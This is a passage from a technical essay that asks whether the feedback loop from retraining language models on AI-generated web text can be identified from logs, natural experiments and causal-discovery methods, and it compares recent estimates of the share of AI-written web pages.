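where μ is the part that past data predict, A is an action that somebody takes because of the forecast, β is the effect of the action and ε is noise. Before deployment A = 0, so β drops out of the equation and every value of β implies the same distribution of data. After deployment A is no longer zero, and a forecast f has an average squared error of

E[(f − μ − ε)²] − 2βE[A(f − μ)] + β²E[A²]

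This expression changes with β because the coefficient of β² is positive, so no method that uses only the earlier data can work out the error after deployment for all values of β.

For example, suppose the forecast is perfect apart from noise (f = μ), the action equals the forecast, the average of μ² is 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The error is 0.25 before deployment and 0.25 + β² afterwards, so the error after deployment is 0.5 if β = 0.5 and 1.25 if β = 1.

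In the running example, a corpus from before the first model contains only human text. It is a good source for estimating the human rate, but it is consistent with every value of b.

Schmitt also shows that feedback can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Let H be a signal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome before deployment be H plus noise with variance 0.25. A bold forecaster predicts H and a cautious one predicts 0.25H. On historical data their squared errors are 0.25 and about 0.81. Now suppose that each unit of the forecast lowers the outcome by k, because too many traders act on the same signal. For a forecaster that predicts sH, the error becomes

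(s(1 + k) − 1)² + 0.25

The bold forecaster is worse whenever k is above 0.6. In Schmitt's illustration, k is 1.35 times the level of adoption, so the bold forecaster becomes worse once adoption passes about 0.44. A developer who chose between the two by their scores on historical data would pick the bold one, even though its error at an adoption level of 1 is 2.07, compared with 0.42 for the cautious one.

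Schmitt calls the theorem an analogue of the reflection problem, but the resemblance is partial. In the school example, the average score varies only together with spending, whereas the action does not vary at all before deployment.

### Complete logs of a deterministic model

After deployment the model's outputs do vary, and a company can record them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that these records may still not be enough when predictions can affect people's outcomes, as a bank's prediction of default can. The log contains each person's features x, the prediction ŷ and the outcome y. The aim is to learn what y would be, on average, for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to a different value.

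If the old model's prediction is a deterministic function f(x), the log contains only one prediction for each x. Let M(x, ŷ) be the true average outcome given features x and prediction ŷ. The function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)) replaces ŷ with the old model's prediction, so it fits the log exactly as well as M does. But if the prediction affects the outcome, h gives the wrong average outcome for at least one new model.

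For example, suppose the outcome is y = 2x + 3ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the prediction, and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x. Every record then satisfies y = 5x. The records would be the same if only the feature affected the outcome (y = 5x) or if only the prediction did (y = 5ŷ). If a new model predicts ŷ = 2x, the true outcome is 8x, but the first explanation implies 5x and the second implies 10x.

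This failure occurs even under favourable assumptions. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors assume that predictions do not change people's features and that a prediction about one person does not affect anyone else. Text on the web violates both, because people change what they write about once a model exists, and they copy phrases from each other.

The same problem arises in retraining if there is no training error. Suppose that θₜ = cₜ exactly, and that human habits persist, so that

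cₜ₊₁ = bθₜ + rcₜ

An analyst can then recover only the sum b + r from the log. Feedback of 0.24 with persistence of 0.7 looks the same as no feedback with persistence of 0.94. Training error helps separate feedback from persistence because it makes the model's rate differ from the rate the corpus alone would imply.

A company that doesn't record its predictions is even worse off. Suppose it learns to predict outcomes from features while one model is in use, then deploys another. If the outcome depends linearly on the prediction, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' result implies that the average squared error grows by the square of the prediction's effect on the outcome times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If the effect is 0.5 and the predictions differ by 2, the error grows by 1. Developers who train on web text usually lack records of predictions.

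### Does time order settle it?

A model's release comes before the text it writes, so one might hope to measure b by regressing each corpus on the previous model. The future cannot cause the past, and a later corpus cannot have affected an earlier model. But the slope of this regression is

b + Cov(wₜ, θₜ₋₁)/Var(θₜ₋₁)

The second term is zero only if the earlier model's rate carries no information about the later human contribution. The rate usually carries some, because the earlier model learned from earlier human writing and people's habits change slowly.

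In the second system in the table, a = 1.2 and b = 0. If the human contributions in successive rounds have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance in the formula is 1.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.4, and the slope is 5.4/8 = 0.675. The slope for this system, which has no feedback, is therefore larger than the true b of 0.5 in the system with a loop.

A steady trend is even more misleading. Suppose human use of a word rises by 2 per round for reasons unrelated to any model, and successive corpora have rates of 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32. If a = 1, b = 0 and u = 10, the models have rates of 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42. Every corpus after the first is 8 below the previous model, so the regression has a slope of 1 and fits perfectly. Adding the previous corpus's rate to the regression does not help, because it is always 10 below the rate of the model trained on that corpus.

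Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2015) examine this use of time order in the social sciences in *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effects*. They found 86 articles from 2014 in leading journals that used an earlier value of an explanatory variable. Of these, 59 either presented this as a remedy for problems such as reverse causation or gave no reason for it. They show that the remedy requires the unobserved common cause not to depend on its own earlier values, which nobody can test without observing that cause. In their simulations, when the common cause persisted over time, the method often found statistically significant effects where the true effect was zero.

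Part of their criticism does not apply to retraining. They mostly consider cases in which the current value has the effect and researchers substitute an earlier one, which weakens the estimate. In retraining, the effect really is delayed, but persistent human habits still bias the estimate.

When the rates do not follow an exact trend, a developer can do better by including the earlier corpora and models in the regression. If human habits simply persist at a constant rate and nothing else connects the variables, this removes the bias. But it doesn't remove the effect of a third firm's model. Suppose that firm's text enters the developer's tuning data in one round and the web in the next, with human writing constant:

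θₜ = cₜ + vₜ

cₜ₊₁ = 0.3vₜ + constant

Here v is the third firm's influence. Since vₜ = θₜ − cₜ, a regression of the next corpus on the current model and corpus gives the model a coefficient of 0.3, even though the model's output never enters the corpus.

Manski argues that modeling delays can help when a process is observed before it reaches equilibrium, because the intermediate steps contain information that can't be seen at equilibrium, but only if the researcher knows the true delay. He found that studies of social effects typically gave no evidence for the delay they assumed. A developer is better placed because it knows its release dates and when it collected its data, but it is less likely to know how long text from each version takes to spread, or when other firms' models learned from it.

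The developer can also observe very few rounds. Five generations of a model provide four pairs of a model and a later corpus. Fitting a line to four points leaves two degrees of freedom, so an estimate must be 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2 in a large sample. If the developer also controls for the previous corpus, the requirement rises to 12.7. Adding a time trend as well makes the regression fit all four points perfectly, whatever the data.

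Using thousands of words adds data points but not releases. A change in architecture or tuning affects many words at once, so the errors for different words are not independent. Lasting differences between words also worsen the problem of persistence, since a word that is common in human writing one year is usually common the next.

### What bounds the logs can support

The data may confine a coefficient to a range even when they do not determine its exact value. Manski recommends starting with what the data imply on their own, then adding assumptions one at a time. Adding assumptions narrows the range but makes the conclusion less credible.

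In the example with variances 8 and 5 and covariance 6, suppose first that u and w are independent. Since u = θ − ac and w = c − bθ, their covariance must be zero:

6 − 5a − 8b + 6ab = 0

so

a = (6 − 8b)/(5 − 6b)

Each value of b now has only one matching a. If neither is negative and the loop gain is below 1, b lies between 0 and 0.75, a between 0 and 1.2, and the gain between 0 and about 0.52. The developer can rule out a gain of 0.9, but not a gain of zero. Leamer (1981) used inequality constraints in a similar way for supply and demand equations in *Is it a Demand Curve, or is it a Supply Curve?*

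An outside limit on feedback narrows the range further. If at most 24% of the corpus is model text and nobody imitates the model, b is at most 0.24. In that case, a is between 1.15 and 1.2, and the gain is at most 0.28. But all these bounds assume that the disturbances are independent. If a third firm's model may affect both u and w, any combination of a and b with a gain other than 1 fits the data.

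A limit on the size of the disturbances can help bound the model's effect on the corpus, even if the disturbances are not independent. *Bounds on a Slope from Size Restrictions*, by Petterson, Seim and Shapiro, shows that economic intuitions about how much unobserved factors fluctuate can help bound a slope, such as the response of demand to price. In retraining, suppose that a new version's rate is 20 above its predecessor's and that the corpus's rate then rises by 8. If the human contribution changed by at most 3 in either direction, the model contributed between 5 and 11 of the change in the corpus, so b is between 0.25 and 0.55. This range excludes zero, so the loop exists if the corpus in turn affects the next model.

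But if the human contribution could have changed by 10, the range is −0.1 to 0.9, and the developer learns almost nothing. The developer can use text from before language models to roughly estimate how fast human use of a word normally changes, but w also includes text from other firms' models, which has no such history. The calculation also assumes that b stayed the same, so it works best for consecutive rounds with similar model shares.

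Sometimes a developer only needs to know that feedback is too weak to matter, and Schmitt gives a bound for this case. If the loss changes by at most L when the outcome changes by one unit, and each unit of action moves the distribution of outcomes by at most κ, then the average loss after deployment differs from the loss on historical data by at most Lκ times the average size of the action. With L = 1, κ = 0.1 and an average action of 2, the difference is at most 0.2. Schmitt points out that a complex model with little influence can therefore be safe to evaluate on historical data, while a simple one that controls a lot of money may not be. But κ can't be estimated from the historical data, because they are consistent with any strength of feedback.

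Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, instead use a measure of how many people respond to a model's predictions. They bound the error that a model trained on a sample will make on the whole population when either group may react to the predictions. In one example, a company tests a navigation app on n drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area, and m of those drivers change their route because of its predictions. The share m/n estimates the response in the wider population. The bound becomes weaker as more people respond, which they describe as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

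They treat m as observable, but an ordinary log might not contain it. A log can record that a driver took a different route from usual, but not which route the driver would have taken without the prediction.

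## What makes the loop identifiable without a planned experiment?

Ordinary logs are ambiguous because the quantities in them change together. An analyst can still identify part of the loop if something made them vary separately, such as randomness in the model's outputs or an outside event that affected only one of them. Each approach relies on an assumption in place of an experiment, and some of these assumptions are much more plausible for a retrained model than others.

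### Recorded predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the effect of a deterministic model's predictions generally cannot be identified from records alone. They also give three conditions under which records are enough to identify the effect of a prediction on the outcome, which corresponds to b in the running example. In each case, the log must contain the predictions.

The first condition is that the deployed model makes its predictions partly at random. People with the same features then receive different predictions, and the analyst can compare their outcomes. This comparison works for any new model whose predictions the deployed model had some chance of making. Some companies already add noise to predictions to protect people's privacy, but a bank could hardly assign interest rates at random.

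Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so a chat service can compare what users wrote after receiving different answers to the same prompt. But this randomness barely changes a word's overall rate. In a billion words of output, a word with a rate of 60 per million appears about 60,000 times, and if each choice is independent, chance changes that number by only about 245, or 0.4%. Sampling can therefore show how one answer affects its reader, but it moves θ too little to show how the whole corpus responds.

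The second condition is that the predictor is more complex than the outcome function. In the paper's example, the outcome is linear in the feature and the prediction, but the prediction is a quadratic function of the feature. Take the earlier outcome y = 2x + 3ŷ, and let the deployed model predict ŷ = x² + x. Every record then satisfies y = 5x + 3x². An analyst who assumes that y = px + qŷ can substitute the predictor to get

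y = (p + q)x + qx²

Only q = 3 and p = 2 match the records, whereas the linear predictor in the earlier example left both undetermined.

The result depends entirely on assuming that the feature's own effect is linear. If the true equation were y = 2x + x² + 2ŷ, every record would satisfy y = 4x + 3x², and the analyst would estimate the prediction's effect as 3 instead of 2. The fit would be perfect, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the log.

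The same method could separate feedback from persistent human habits. Suppose θₜ = cₜ + 0.01cₜ² and cₜ₊₁ = 0.24θₜ + 0.7cₜ. Each corpus is then 0.94 times the previous one plus 0.0024 times its square, and dividing 0.0024 by 0.01 gives b = 0.24, the weight on θₜ. But a slight curve in human habits could produce the same squared term. People may well drop rare words faster than common ones, so the squared term is weak evidence of feedback.

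The third condition is that the predictions are discrete while the features are continuous. Suppose the tagger from the earlier example gives each photo a score and outputs "doctor" if the score is above 0.5. Photos that score 0.49 and 0.51 are almost equally ambiguous, so people who tag by hand should treat them alike. If "doctor" makes up 38% of the tags users post with the first group and 62% with the second, the tagger's output caused the 24-percentage-point jump, and b = 0.24. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

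The jump gives the prediction's effect everywhere if the effects of the features and the prediction are additive, and only near the threshold otherwise. I consider this the most convincing of the three conditions for a retrained classifier, because its developer knows the threshold exactly.

However, the developer must also link each prediction to the tag that later enters the corpus, which it can do on its own platform but rarely on the open web.

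Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on census records. They kept the real features of 200,000 people but simulated the outcomes, so they knew how strongly the predictions affected the outcomes. They fitted a model to data from one income predictor and tested it on data from another, which they had trained on shuffled labels to make its predictions very different.

When the first predictor was linear and deterministic, the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and did worse on the new data than a model that ignored predictions. When the researchers added noise to the first predictor, gave it squared terms or rounded its outputs, the fitted model did as well as one trained directly on the new data. Even a little noise was enough. With only 5,000 records, though, errors grew as the second predictor moved further from the first, so the researchers recommend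 changing a deployed model gradually. The outcomes were simulated to meet the conditions, so the experiment shows that the method works when the conditions hold, but not how often real outcomes meet them.

### Adjusting for a recommender's own estimates

Krauth and colleagues use recorded predictions to keep the loop from distorting training. They imagine one user who likes drama and horror films and another who likes drama and science fiction. If a system happens to recommend dramas to both at first, both rate them highly, and the system recommends more dramas. Eventually it predicts the same taste for both users. The usual training method makes this worse because it pools the ratings from every round as if they were collected independently.

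Users' true preferences confound the effect of today's recommendations on today's ratings, because they affect the ratings directly and the recommendations through past ratings. Nobody observes these preferences, but past ratings influence recommendations only through the system's estimate of what each user likes, which the operator has on record. Conditioning on that estimate blocks the path from true preferences to recommendations, so the operator can identify how users would rate an item if someone set the recommendation from outside the system.

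Their algorithm, causal adjustment for feedback loops, makes this correction by reweighting the ratings in the training loss. It needs the probability that the system recommended each item given the past data, which the operator can calculate. Standard adjustments require every item to have some chance of being recommended at every step, but this one also works when the system can recommend an item to each user only once. In simulations, it improved predictions more than earlier corrections did.

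The adjustment is plausible on a platform that controls what its users see. If users also find films through friends, their preferences affect what they rate through a path that is missing from the log. The problem is worse on the open web, where people choose which model outputs to publish and the developer has no record of why.

### Disturbances that are not normally distributed

If the disturbances are not normally distributed, the rates of many words can provide more information than their variances and covariances alone. Suppose that u and w, measured from their averages, are independent and each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the solution is θ = 2w + 2u and c = 2w + u, so the pair (θ, c) takes the values (4, 3), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−4, −3) with equal probability.

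The variances are 8 and 5 and the covariance is 6, the same as in the earlier comparison of four systems. One of those systems had no feedback, with a = 1.2 and b = 0. If that system were correct, the training error would be θ − 1.2c and the human contribution would be c. But in these data, θ − 1.2c is always 0.4 when c = 3 and always −1.2 when c = 1. These two disturbances are uncorrelated but not independent, so an analyst who assumes independent disturbances can reject that system.

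*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues, 2012) develops this idea into a general method. Independent component analysis searches for combinations of the observed variables that are statistically independent. If the disturbances are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, it recovers the disturbances, but not their scale or order.

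In the running example, the method finds multiples of θ − ac and c − bθ, but not which of them belongs to the model. If the first does, we get the original equations back. If it belongs to the corpus instead, we have to solve it for c and the other one for θ:

c = θ/a − u/a

θ = c/b − w/b

The coefficients are now 1/b in the model's equation and 1/a in the corpus's equation, so the gain is 1/(ab), or 1/g. Both systems fit the data perfectly. For example, if a = 0.8, b = 0.5, u = 30 and w = 12, the original system has a gain of 0.4. The alternative has coefficients of 2 and 1.25, a gain of 2.5, a training error of −24 and a human contribution of −37.5. Both systems give c = 45 and θ = 66.

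If we assume that the loop is stable, with a gain between −1 and 1, only the first system remains. This adds little to the assumption that the data come from an equilibrium, because retraining approaches an equilibrium only if the loop is stable. But an analyst who assumes stability cannot then use the estimate as evidence of it. In this example, the alternative is also impossible because people cannot use a word a negative number of times.

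This choice does not affect whether the loop exists. The alternative requires dividing by a and b, so if either is zero, there is only one candidate, and it has no loop. If both are nonzero, both candidates contain a loop.

Word rates are probably far from normally distributed, because models overuse a few words, such as "emphasize", much more than others. The assumption that the loop has reached equilibrium is less safe. Suppose each word's u and w stay the same from round to round, and the analyst applies the method to the second corpus and the model trained on it. That corpus contains the effect of u from only one earlier model, so the estimated gain is g/(1 + g). In the example, this is 0.29 instead of 0.4, and applying the method one round later gives 0.36.

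### Hidden causes and longer loops

If a third firm's model affects both u and w, the two observed variables reflect three independent influences. In *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) work out which systems remain indistinguishable in such cases. They show that, once superfluous hidden variables are removed, the data determine the total effect of each influence on each observed variable, but again not the scale or order of the influences.

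In the running example, let a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, and suppose one unit of the third firm's influence adds 1 to both u and w. The change in θ per unit of change in c is then 0.8 for the human contribution, 2 for training error and 1.2 for the third firm. The gain is the first ratio divided by the second, or 0.4. But the analyst does not know which ratio belongs to which influence, so a stable loop could also have a gain of 0.6 (1.2/2) or 0.67 (0.8/1.2).

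In both wrong candidates, the hidden influence directly raises the word's rate in one place and lowers it in the other, so an analyst who is confident the third firm's model pushes both rates in the same direction can rule out both candidates. Without that knowledge, the analyst cannot even be sure that the loop exists. If b were 0 in this example, a loop with a gain of 0.44 would fit the data equally well.

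The ambiguity grows quickly in larger systems. Dai and colleagues counted 480,640 graphs with five variables, including two hidden variables that are not superfluous. These graphs form 783 groups whose members are indistinguishable from one another, with an average of about 600 graphs per group. The researchers describe their algorithm for recovering such a group as a proof of concept, partly because the form of independent component analysis it requires is inefficient in practice.

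*Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger assumption, that the confounders are normally distributed while the other disturbances are not. Only one stable system then fits the data, provided no two loops share a variable. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that a confounder often combines many small factors, which together are approximately normal. A confounder that is a single firm's model does not combine many small factors, and its overused words are probably as unevenly distributed as those of the developer's own model. *Differentiable Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Gaussian Models with Latent Confounders* (Khorasani, Najar and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the confounders and other disturbances are all normally distributed, the data generally do not determine a unique graph.

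Knowing which variables share a loop is sometimes enough. Lacerda and colleagues simulated 15,000 data points from a system in which x₁ affects a loop x₂ → x₃ → x₄ → x₂, and x₂ affects x₅. Their method returned two candidates, one with the loop reversed and x₁ affecting x₄ instead of x₂. The loop's gain is 0.6 in one direction and 1.67 in the other.

Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026) prove in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* that all such candidates have the same groups, with x₁ affecting the loop and the loop affecting x₅. The result does not require stability, and their algorithm finds the groups without listing every candidate. For retraining, the algorithm could show that the model, web pages and filtered corpus share a loop while a benchmark score lies outside it, but not how the stages inside the loop affect each other. It also assumes no hidden confounders,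 which is its least plausible assumption for text on the web.

### Differences between periods

A confounder is less of a problem if its influence stays constant while other things change. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) uses data from several environments, such as experimental conditions or consecutive blocks of time. The causal coefficients must be the same in every environment, while the variance of outside shifts to the variables changes. Shifts to different variables must be uncorrelated. The analyst does not need to know which variables the shifts affected or how large they were.

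For the running example, the method follows from u = θ − ac and w = c − bθ, which give

Cov(u, w) = (1 + ab)Cov(θ, c) − aVar(c) − bVar(θ)

If a third firm's influence makes u and w covary by the same amount in every period, the left side cancels when we subtract one period from another. Writing Δ for the change between two periods, we get

(1 + ab)ΔCov(θ, c) − aΔVar(c) − bΔVar(θ) = 0

One comparison gives one equation for two unknowns, so we need a second comparison, which requires at least three periods. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that three environments are the minimum in general. Three are also almost always enough if the sizes of the shifts vary independently.

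Suppose the variances of u and w are both 1 in the first period and their covariance is 0.5. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the observed values across words are:

| Period | Var(θ) | Var(c) | Cov(θ, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Second (variance of u rises to 2) | 16 | 8 | 11 |
| Third (variance of w is 2 instead) | 16 | 11 | 13 |

Comparing the second and third periods with the first gives

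2(1 + ab) − a − 4b = 0

4(1 + ab) − 4a − 4b = 0

The second equation simplifies to (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0. If a = 1, the first equation gives b = 0.5, and if b = 1, it gives a = 2. The two solutions have gains of 0.5 and 2, so the data are again consistent with both g and 1/g. Rothenhäusler and colleagues exclude the second solution by assuming that the product of the coefficients around every loop is below 1 in absolute value.

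The method works when the confounder is constant, but a growing confounder biases the estimate. If the covariance of u and w also rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the third period, the estimated gain is 0.56 instead of 0.5. A more serious problem is that a and b usually change between versions. Comparing languages or topics within one version keeps the training procedure the same, but the model share may still differ between them. With more than three environments, the equations may have no common solution, which would show that some assumption is wrong.

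The method also requires direct measurements of the variables. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that shifts alone do not identify the loop if each measurement is an unknown mixture of the underlying variables. Word counts avoid this problem, but a classifier's tone scores have it if they also depend on the text's topic.

Deployment can divide the data into a period before the model was in use and a period after. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) considers systems that warn of a bad outcome so that somebody can prevent it. If the warnings work, a model retrained on the resulting data underestimates the risk and stops giving them. The developer wants to know the risk without the system, but data from after deployment do not contain it.

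They show that this risk is identifiable if the developer has measured, before and after deployment, a set of variables that together carry the system's whole effect on the outcome. Suppose a hospital's alarm affects patients only by changing who receives treatment. After deployment, doctors treat 80% of high-risk patients, and the outcome is bad for 10% of treated and 50% of untreated patients, or 18% overall. If doctors treated only 20% before deployment, the risk without the alarm is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. This calculation fails if doctors used to reserve treatment for the sickest patients, because the patients treated before deployment would then differ from those treated after. For web text, the developer would have to record every way in which a model changes what people publish, which seems out of reach.

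### Combining several interventions

Some events come close to experiments, but identifying the whole loop requires the right combination of them. *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for linear systems. The central requirement is the pair condition, which says that for every ordered pair of variables, some intervention must set the first while leaving the second free to respond.

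The running example has two ordered pairs. An event that sets the model's rate while the corpus responds identifies b, and an event that sets the corpus's rate while the model responds identifies a. An event that sets both rates doesn't identify either parameter. The result holds even with hidden confounders, because setting a variable from outside stops all its usual causes from affecting it.

With more variables, one event covers only some of the pairs. In a system of three variables, an event that sets x₁ covers the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₃) but not the other four. Intervening on each variable separately always satisfies the condition, but setting several variables at once sometimes takes fewer events. For example, four events are enough for six variables if each variable is set in a different pair of events. Sethuraman and Fekri (2025), in *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under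 Unmeasured Confounders*, note that the corresponding requirement for nonlinear systems with loops and confounders is still unknown.

Natural events tend to push a word's rate up or down while its usual causes keep operating, and they rarely hold it at a fixed value. *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt et al.) allows these "soft" interventions as well as ones that fix a variable's value, but the analyst still has to know which variables each event affected directly.

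### Instruments from natural events

An instrument uses exactly this kind of push. Suppose an event z changes the model directly but affects the corpus only through the model:

θ = ac + pz + u

c = bθ + w

Here p is the event's direct effect on the model. If z is independent of w, taking the covariance of the second equation with z gives Cov(c, z) = bCov(θ, z), so

b = Cov(c, z)/Cov(θ, z)

If the event raises the model's rate by 20 and the corpus's rate by 4.8, then b = 4.8/20 = 0.24. The formula remains valid if a third firm's model affects both u and w, as long as that firm's influence is unrelated to z.

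This instrument does not identify the gain because it provides no estimate of a. At equilibrium, the event changes the model's rate by p/(1 − g). An increase of 20 could come from a direct effect of 15.2 and a gain of 0.24, or from a direct effect of 10 and a gain of 0.5. The analyst therefore needs a second instrument that changes the corpus directly and affects the model only through the corpus. A large website's decision to block crawlers might be one. If losing the site lowers the word's rate by 5 in both the corpus and the next model, then a = 1 and g = 0.24. But the developer may change its training mixture in response, and then the decision also affects the model by a route other than the corpus.

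A single instrument z can sometimes rule out the loop. If the corpus's rate is independent of z once we know the model's rate, the two rates are not on a common loop. Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery In The Presence Of Cycles*, prove that independence tests can exclude particular loops in this way, provided that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph. A dependence does not prove that there is a loop, since a confounder of the two rates would also produce that dependence.

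Release dates are the most obvious candidate instruments. The developer knows them exactly, and a new version may use some words much more than the old one. But a release also attracts publicity, and other firms may release models at about the same time. If the publicity and other releases raise the human contribution by 3 in the example above, the estimate of b becomes (4.8 + 3)/20 = 0.39. Comparing many words does not remove the earlier problem of trends in human writing, because words that are already spreading among people will often become more common in the new version too. Changes that come only from fine-tuning are better instruments, unless the tuning data contain text from another firm's model that is also on the web.

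Outages remove model text for a short time. Suppose the model uses a word 34 times per million words, and the word's rate in new web text falls from 26.4 to 24 during an outage. If all text published during the outage is human-written, the model's usual share of new text is 2.4/(34 − 24) = 0.24. An outage is too short for people to lose habits they picked up from the model, so this estimate includes only text that comes directly from it. The main threat to the estimate is that users switch to another firm's model or wait until the service returns. We also learn little about the next model from an outage, because a six-hour outage affects less than 0.1% of a year's text.

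Regional bans last longer, so they can also capture imitation. If a word's rate rises by 2 in a region without the model and by 6.8 in similar regions with it, the model accounts for 4.8 of the rise, assuming human writing would have changed equally in both. People in the banned region may still use the model through foreign connections, read text from elsewhere or adopt a local competitor. These make the regions more similar and the estimated effect too small. A ban does not identify *a* either if the next model is trained on all the regions together.

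An instrument must also have a large enough effect on its target. If chance changes the corpus's rate by about 0.5, the error in b is about 0.025 when the event moves the model by 20, but 0.5 when it moves the model by 1. Jin and colleagues mention recent methods that allow two variables to affect each other and tolerate some invalid instruments, but these also need several candidate instruments. For a developer with few releases, a regional difference that affects many words is probably more useful than another date.

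| Route | Main assumption | What it identifies | Likely violation in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing randomness | The old model could have made each of the new model's predictions | Effect of a prediction on its outcome | Overall word rates barely vary |
| Complex predictor | The outcome function has a known, simpler form | Effect of a prediction on its outcome | Human habits are also nonlinear |
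| Discrete outputs | Everything else changes smoothly at the threshold | Effect of a label, at least near the threshold | Developers cannot link outputs to web text |
| Recommender adjustment | Past ratings affect recommendations only through recorded estimates | Effect of a recommendation on ratings | Users find items elsewhere |
| Non-normal disturbances | Disturbances are independent and the loop is stable | a, b and g | Another firm's model affects both disturbances |
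| Three or more periods | Only uncorrelated shifts change, and the loop is stable | a, b and g | Developers change the training procedure |
| Variables recorded before and after deployment | The system's whole effect passes through them | Effect of deployment | Some effects go unrecorded |
| Pair condition | Events set known variables in a linear system | a, b and g | Events push rates without fixing them |
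| Instrument for the model | The event reaches the corpus only through the model | b | Releases coincide with changes in human writing |
| Added instrument for the corpus | The event reaches the model only through the corpus | a, and with b the gain g | Developers adjust their training mixture |

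## Do AI text on the web or signs of model collapse reveal the loop?

Few people outside the company that runs a model have its logs or a good instrument, so public arguments for the loop rely mostly on how much AI text the web contains, or on signs that models trained on such text are getting worse. In the running example, the amount of AI text is evidence about b, the model's effect on the corpus. Signs that models are getting worse are supposed to show the effect of the whole loop.

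### Counting AI text

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough of the recent counts, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The pages came from 71 snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the latest snapshot contain text that a model wrote or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

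AI text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which is higher for sites that other well-linked sites link to. The share of AI text was 11.6% in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least central, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The share also varied by language, from 32.8% for pages only in English to 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. These differences remained when they compared pages with a similar mix of other characteristics.

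All such counts depend on detectors that make mistakes. Let p be the true share of AI pages, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI pages it flags) and r its false-positive rate (the share of human pages it flags). The flagged share is then f = sp + r(1 − p), which gives

p = (f − r)/(s − r)

To estimate r, Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, although they had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. These flags were almost certainly mistakes, since Pangram's commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same period.

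Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of AI pages from the web. In collections of known AI text, the open detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text but only 36% of non-English text. Suppose it flags 26.8% of English pages. With a false positive rate r = 0.045 and sensitivity s = 0.725, the true share of AI pages is 32.8%. If newer models are harder to detect and s is really 0.6, the true share is 40%.

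Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that after 2021 they can separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of AI text only by assuming in advance how much sensitivity is likely to change. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on English-language web pages, but their model estimates that it did little better than chance on them. The result therefore depends heavily on one detector, and the narrow 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% depends on the model's assumptions.

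### Why the counts differ

The Pew study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and open detector but found signs of AI in only 10% of English pages from July 2026. That is less than a third of the figure Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages a month later.

Pew did not correct for detector error, but that explains little of the gap. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, which is roughly what Pew found before ChatGPT, and a sensitivity of 0.725, the correction raises Pew's 10% to 12.6%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and only 58% of archived pages met their criteria. If only 58% of Pew's pages met those criteria and none of the others contained AI text, leaving the others out would raise the share to about 22%. Different cut-off scores for counting a page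 as AI may explain part of the remaining 11 points. Pew's cut-off seems stricter, since it produced fewer false positives, and a stricter cut-off also misses more AI text.

The Pew Research Center's figure was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. However, Pew found publication dates on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) gives an even higher figure. Graphite, a marketing company, ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. It classified about half of the articles published in early 2026 as mainly AI-written. Each detector made mistakes on fewer than 2% of test articles on average, but Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that people had edited. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*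 (2026), many articles now mix human and AI writing.

He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) count sites instead of pages in *DeGenTWeb*. They note that if 5% of sites were mostly AI-written, and a detector found all of them but also flagged 1% of the others, about one in six flagged sites would be a false positive. To reduce such errors, they combine scores from 15 pages per site, and misclassify only 0.12% of human-written sites.

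| Count | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026, with AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026, with signs of AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026, mainly AI-written | 50% |
| He and colleagues | Sites with English prose, January to July 2026, mostly AI-written | 20.9% |

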